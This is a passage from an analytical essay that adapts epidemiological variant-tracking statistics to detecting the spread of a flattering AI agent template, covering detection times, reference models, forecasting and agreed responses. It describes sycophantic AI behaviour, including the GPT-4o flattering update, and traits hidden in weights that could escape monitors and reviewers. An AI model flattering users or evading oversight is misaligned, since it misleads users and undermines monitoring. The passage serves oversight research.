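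Suppose 5% of runs in consumer chat and 0.1% of runs in coding come from the flattering template. If consumer chat grows from 40% to 60% of all runs, the template's overall share rises from 2.1% to 3.0%, even though its share within each setting stays the same. On the log-odds scale, this rise looks like four weeks of growth at s = 0.1. Tracking the template's share separately within each setting removes the error.

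Settings can also differ in how early a variant takes hold. In the Massachusetts data, most lineages reached half of cases in colleges before they did elsewhere. The exception was BA.5, which rose in June 2022, when colleges were not in session. Colleges tested people without symptoms, which Moreno and colleagues considered as a possible explanation for their apparent lead, but schools, workplaces and nursing homes did so too and had no such early rise. Nobody seems to have worked out in which groups of AI agent users variants take hold first, and samples broken down by setting would be a way to find out.

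### Reference models and fixed tests

Lineage counts cannot show how agents behave, so a monitor also needs a measure of behaviour that stays comparable over the years. One way is to give the same test questions every week to a random sample of current agents and to a frozen reference, a saved model and template that nobody updates. The same grader marks both sets of answers, and the monitor records the difference.

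A new mix of customers has no effect on this difference, because the questions stay the same. A stricter version of the grader has no effect either, as long as it affects both sets of answers equally. An update to the model that current agents run on does affect the difference, because the reference still runs on the old model. This is useful because people would want to know if an update had made every agent more flattering. To separate such an update from the spread of a template, the monitor can also test a plain template on the current model.

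The reference adds its own sampling noise. If the monitor grades as many reference answers as live ones, the noise in the difference is about 1.4 times the noise in a single reading. But if the comparison removes nine tenths of the weekly wander, the detection floor in the worked example still falls from about 1.5% to 0.3%, and the alarm comes in about week 80 instead of week 96.

A reference cannot cancel changes that affect only the live agents, such as what they learn from their users, but the choice of questions can help. In their simulations, Helm and colleagues used 40 questions with permanent answers and ten whose answers changed, as answers about the weather do. Agents that kept updating their memories answered the first 40 almost perfectly, while their accuracy on the other ten fluctuated. Questions with permanent answers are therefore better for a comparison that has to last for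 years.

The reference also has to remain available. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Anthropic has said the model behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 will stay the same for its lifetime, but a sweep that takes 138 weeks could outlast a commercial model. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights indefinitely. If the reference has to change, running the old and new references side by side for a few months would show how much of the difference comes from the switch.

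### Measuring growth

With a marker, a monitor can estimate s directly by plotting a template's log-odds each week and fitting a straight line. A sample of n runs contains about np carriers, so while the template is rare, each week's log-odds have a standard error of about 1/√(np). The slope of a line through T weekly points then has a standard error of about √(12/(npT³)). The cube appears because a longer record has more points and also spreads them further apart. Setting s equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

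T = (12z²/(n p s²))^(1/3).

In the worked example, a monitor that starts counting when the template is at 0.1% has about a 50% chance of detecting growth at z = 2 within about 8 weeks, and a 90% chance within about 11 weeks. Detection at 8 weeks leaves about 60 weeks before dominance.

A monitor that has recorded the marker from the beginning can do much better. By week 46 it has logged about ten carriers, and their dates alone are good evidence of growth. If the template's share had been constant, the sightings would be about 23 weeks old on average. With s = 0.1 they average only about ten weeks old, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

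Extra sampling has a limited effect because the time to detection is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of checks. Eight times as many checks halve the detection time, and splitting the sample evenly among eight settings doubles that time, unless the template is concentrated in one of them.

More checks also cannot remove real fluctuations in a template's popularity. If random events shift its log-odds by 0.2 in a typical week, as in the earlier example of noisy selection, detecting growth of 0.1 per week at two standard errors takes about 16 weeks, even with perfect counts.

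#### Watching thousands of lineages

If a library tests 10,000 lineages at a 5% error rate each, and none has an advantage, about 500 will still seem to be spreading or declining. A strict correction divides the error rate by the number of lineages, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 4.6. Detection then takes about 75% longer. The table shows the effect for a monitor that starts counting when a template is at 0.1% and checks 10,000 runs a week.

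| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks to detect growth, one lineage | 3 | 8 | 36 |
| Weeks then left before dominance | 11 | 61 | 654 |
| Weeks to detect growth, 10,000 lineages | 5 | 14 | 63 |
| Weeks then left before dominance | 9 | 56 | 628 |

The formula slightly overstates the detection times because it ignores the template's growth during the count.

The correction delays detection of the template in the worked example by only five or six weeks and avoids hundreds of false alarms. But if s = 0.5 and a response takes 26 weeks, better statistics cannot help once a template reaches 0.1%, because it is then less than 14 weeks from a majority.

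The rise in accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' control runs had a p-value of 0.039, which by itself would usually count as significant. But they had run 12 tests, and correcting for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method raised the p-value to 0.117, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The method applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each p-value after it.

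A library could also use the looser 5% test as a screen and put 100 fixed questions only to the lineages that stand out. Out of 10,000 lineages, that would be about 500, so the library would grade 50,000 answers instead of a million. The screen would need repeating, and each round would add new false alarms, but each false alarm would take only 100 questions to check.

### Comparing variants before release

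A template's rarity no longer matters if the library measures its advantage before anyone can copy it. The library could give the new template to one random group of users and the old one to another, then count how many copies each group makes and keeps.

Suppose users replace their agents about once a week and choose independently. To have a 90% chance of detecting s = 0.1, the library needs about 2,000 users in each group for one week. For s = 0.01, it needs about 210,000 users per group, or a much longer trial. So the fast variants, which leave too little time after release, are the easiest to detect before release.

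Levy and colleagues made a similar check on their yeast. They took 33 cells from lineages that seemed to have an advantage and grew each in direct competition with another strain. Apart from a few outliers, the results agreed well with the advantages they had estimated from barcode counts (R² = 0.81).

A short trial cannot show whether an advantage will last, and its result may not apply to other users. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that researchers can measure the intensity of selection, but that the result is typically specific to one population and domain. For example, programmers might ignore a template that teachers readily copy.

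The library's operators also have to work out why a template has a copying advantage. It may be better, or it may only be more flattering, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update was. They should worry when a template spreads faster and also does worse on a test of something users do not notice, such as whether it corrects their mistakes.

### Alarms based on projected lead time

Many monitors raise an alarm at a fixed level. An alarm at 1% leaves 9 weeks when s = 0.5, 46 weeks when s = 0.1 and 460 weeks when s = 0.01. If the response takes 26 weeks, the alarm comes too late in the first case and years too early in the last. A better rule is to raise the alarm when the lead time projected from p and the estimated s falls to R plus a safety margin. Because s is uncertain, the cautious choice is to use its highest plausible value.

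In the worked example, growth becomes detectable in week 77. The estimate of s is then about 0.1, but anything up to 0.2 is plausible. The projected lead time is 61 weeks at the central estimate and 31 weeks at the high one. After another eight weeks of counting, the high estimate falls to about 0.13, and the lead time projected from it rises to 40 weeks. But if s had been 0.2, the same wait would have left 23 weeks for a response that needs 26. It would be safer to start preparing in week 77 and keep counting.

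Forecasts of virus variants use essentially the same calculation. Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) tested such forecasts in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*. They reconstructed the data available in eight countries on 24 dates in 2022 and compared forecasts from those data with what happened. The simplest of their four forecasting models gives each variant a constant advantage.

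For forecasts 30 days ahead, that model's median error was between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the country. Its mean error was higher, from 5.8 to 12 points, because a minority of forecasts were badly wrong. The low medians partly reflect easy cases, since in the United States even assuming no change gave a median error of 2 points. But the model's mean error there was 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 for assuming no change.

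The forecasts were weakest in a new variant's first one to three weeks, when early warning would need them most. Few sequences were available then, and estimates of the variant's advantage changed sharply. The models' 95% intervals were also too narrow. In the countries with the most sequencing, they contained the actual frequencies less than half the time. Abousamra and colleagues suggest that this was partly because variants' advantages change as they evolve, so a monitor of AI agents should also allow a wider margin than sampling error alone would give.

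About 200 sequences a week were enough for most of the achievable forecast accuracy, and more than 1,000 brought no further improvement. Forecasts for countries with few sequences improved when the model pooled their data with other countries' data. Template libraries that are each too small to estimate a template's advantage could pool their counts in the same way.

*Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness* provides an example of a successful early ranking. In mid-January 2022, its model estimated that BA.2 was the fittest lineage to date, and BA.2 was among the lineages that then spread rapidly around the world.

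Longer forecasts require an explanation of why a variant has an advantage. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* defines a variant's relative fitness as a difference in growth rates that can change over time. In *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape*, the advantage depends on how many people are still susceptible to each variant. This model reproduced the turning points of several variants, including BA.2 in April and May 2022. A similar model for the flattering template might track how many users had already tried it and grown tired of it.

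A virus variant growing at Alpha's rate in Portugal gains as much in 30 days as the flattering template does in 27 weeks. A 27-week forecast for the template wouldn't necessarily be as accurate as a 30-day forecast for the variant, because a forecast based on today's templates can't include a rival that nobody has written yet. Abousamra and colleagues describe the same limit for future mutations.

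### Why a sweep may come without slowing down

Ecologists have looked for a more general warning sign that doesn't need a marker or a named trait. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) defines it as a system's increasingly slow response to small disturbances as its dominant eigenvalue, which sets the speed of recovery, approaches zero. A lake close to a sudden change may take longer to recover from each disturbance. The measurements then vary more, and each one resembles the previous one more closely.

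A sweep under constant selection need not show these warning signs. While the flattering template is rare, its share grows at a rate of s = 0.1 per week, so the population without it is already unstable when the first copy appears, and no recovery rate is approaching zero. If a popular blogger doubles the number of flattering agents overnight, the log-odds jump by 0.69 and the sweep stays about seven weeks ahead of schedule. The jump has the same effect early or late in the rise, so there is no slowing recovery to detect.

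The signal could appear if s changed gradually from negative to positive, perhaps because users were coming to enjoy flattery they once disliked. At s = −0.2, a burst of copying fades by half in 3.5 weeks. At s = −0.02 it takes 35 weeks, and above zero it no longer fades. This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which two fixed points exchange stability (*Illusions of Criticality*, 2024). Here, the population without flattery becomes unstable and the population in which everyone flatters becomes stable. Boettiger and colleagues report that critical slowing down precedes such transitions, and describe an experiment in which water fleas showed it before their population collapsed for lack of food. A library could therefore monitor whether unpopular templates start to take longer to fade after a promotion.

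Even then the signal is unreliable, because it can appear before a smooth change with no tipping point and may be missing before an abrupt one. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that transitions caused by random shocks are not expected to show the usual pattern. In Chassang's model, for example, a chance influx could push selfish agents past the one-third threshold without warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse. Counting carriers is a much better way to detect a slow sweep.

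### Responses agreed in advance

A shorter R also makes early warning easier. Suppose people argue about whether to act for 20 of the 26 weeks in the assumed response, and an advance agreement, like the plans Brent recommended for pesticides, cuts this to two weeks. R then falls to eight weeks. For s = 0.1, the highest prevalence at which an alarm is still useful rises from 6.9% to 31%. For the fast variant, s = 0.5, shortening R helps more than any improvement in sampling could. It raises the highest useful prevalence from about two in a million to 1.8%, which a monitor with a marker can easily detect.

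*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes that regulators could require AI systems to stop interacting for a time, or return to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses certain thresholds. Stock exchanges already have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Because these respond to sudden change, a slow sweep would never trip a similar breaker for AI systems. A threshold for slow sweeps would have to use the projected lead time or the total change since a fixed date.

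The response can also come in stages. A library might stop recommending a template as soon as its growth is clear, and delete it only after it has been tested and found harmful. Stopping the recommendations does little damage if the alarm is false, and it would immediately slow a template that spreads mainly through them.

### What exists in 2026

Some research systems already keep the necessary records on a small scale. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, where six AI agents do research at a time. When one leaves, its replacement can inherit its lineage, including its name and private notes, as when Noesis III succeeds Noesis II. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) traced the parents of agents that a program improved over several generations. In two of three runs, one first-generation agent was the parent of almost every later agent, which would have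 been hard to see without records of parentage.

On a larger scale, records of model ancestry are separate from records of expressed values. Hugging Face's family trees do not show how many people run each model, and Anthropic's counts of the values Claude expresses do not show which template or memory each conversation used. Measuring s for a value would require both kinds of record for the same agents.

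*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends several tools that could help with early warning. Unique agent identifiers would let people monitor agents and build up reputations for them. "Ecosystem graphs" would document how datasets, models and applications depend on one another, and "reward reports" would cover agents that continue to learn after release. The paper also recommends monitoring whole networks of agents, including how often AI systems deal with each other instead of with people. To monitor lineages, identifiers would also have to include each agent's parent, which they don't need just to establish trust.

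### What stands in the way

Many agents run where no company can count them. Anyone can download a model with public weights, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Helm and colleagues describe, runs on the user's own computer and has a lasting memory. The code for closed systems can also leak. Li and colleagues report that a packaging error exposed the 512,000 lines of code behind Anthropic's coding agent, and that people copied the code to other sites within hours.

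Unregistered agents matter less if they resemble registered ones, because a sample of those would still reveal the trend. But if 30% of agents are unregistered and the flattering template spreads only among them, it can reach 30% of the whole population without the monitor detecting any carriers. Deleting registered copies would make this more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that open-source agents may be hard to restrict after release, and that the people and computers involved are spread across many jurisdictions.

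Counting lineages raises fewer privacy problems than judging behaviour, since a count needs only an identifier and a date. But a very rare identifier might point to one person, and every new variant starts out rare. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests developing privacy-preserving methods, such as computing on encrypted data. A library could use them to publish totals without revealing who runs which variant.

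Early warning also needs funding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects companies to build infrastructure that makes agents more useful, such as shared communication protocols, but to underinvest in tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. It suggests this underinvestment may justify government support. The operator of a template library who earns money from its most popular templates has little reason to pay for tests that might force their removal.

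Unknown traits would remain a problem even with complete records. Reviewers can see from lineage counts that a template is spreading before anyone knows why, but they still have to work out what distinguishes it and whether that matters. This may take minutes if the trait is an explicit instruction to praise the user, but if it is in the weights and shows in one conversation in a thousand, a reviewer could test the template for months without finding it.
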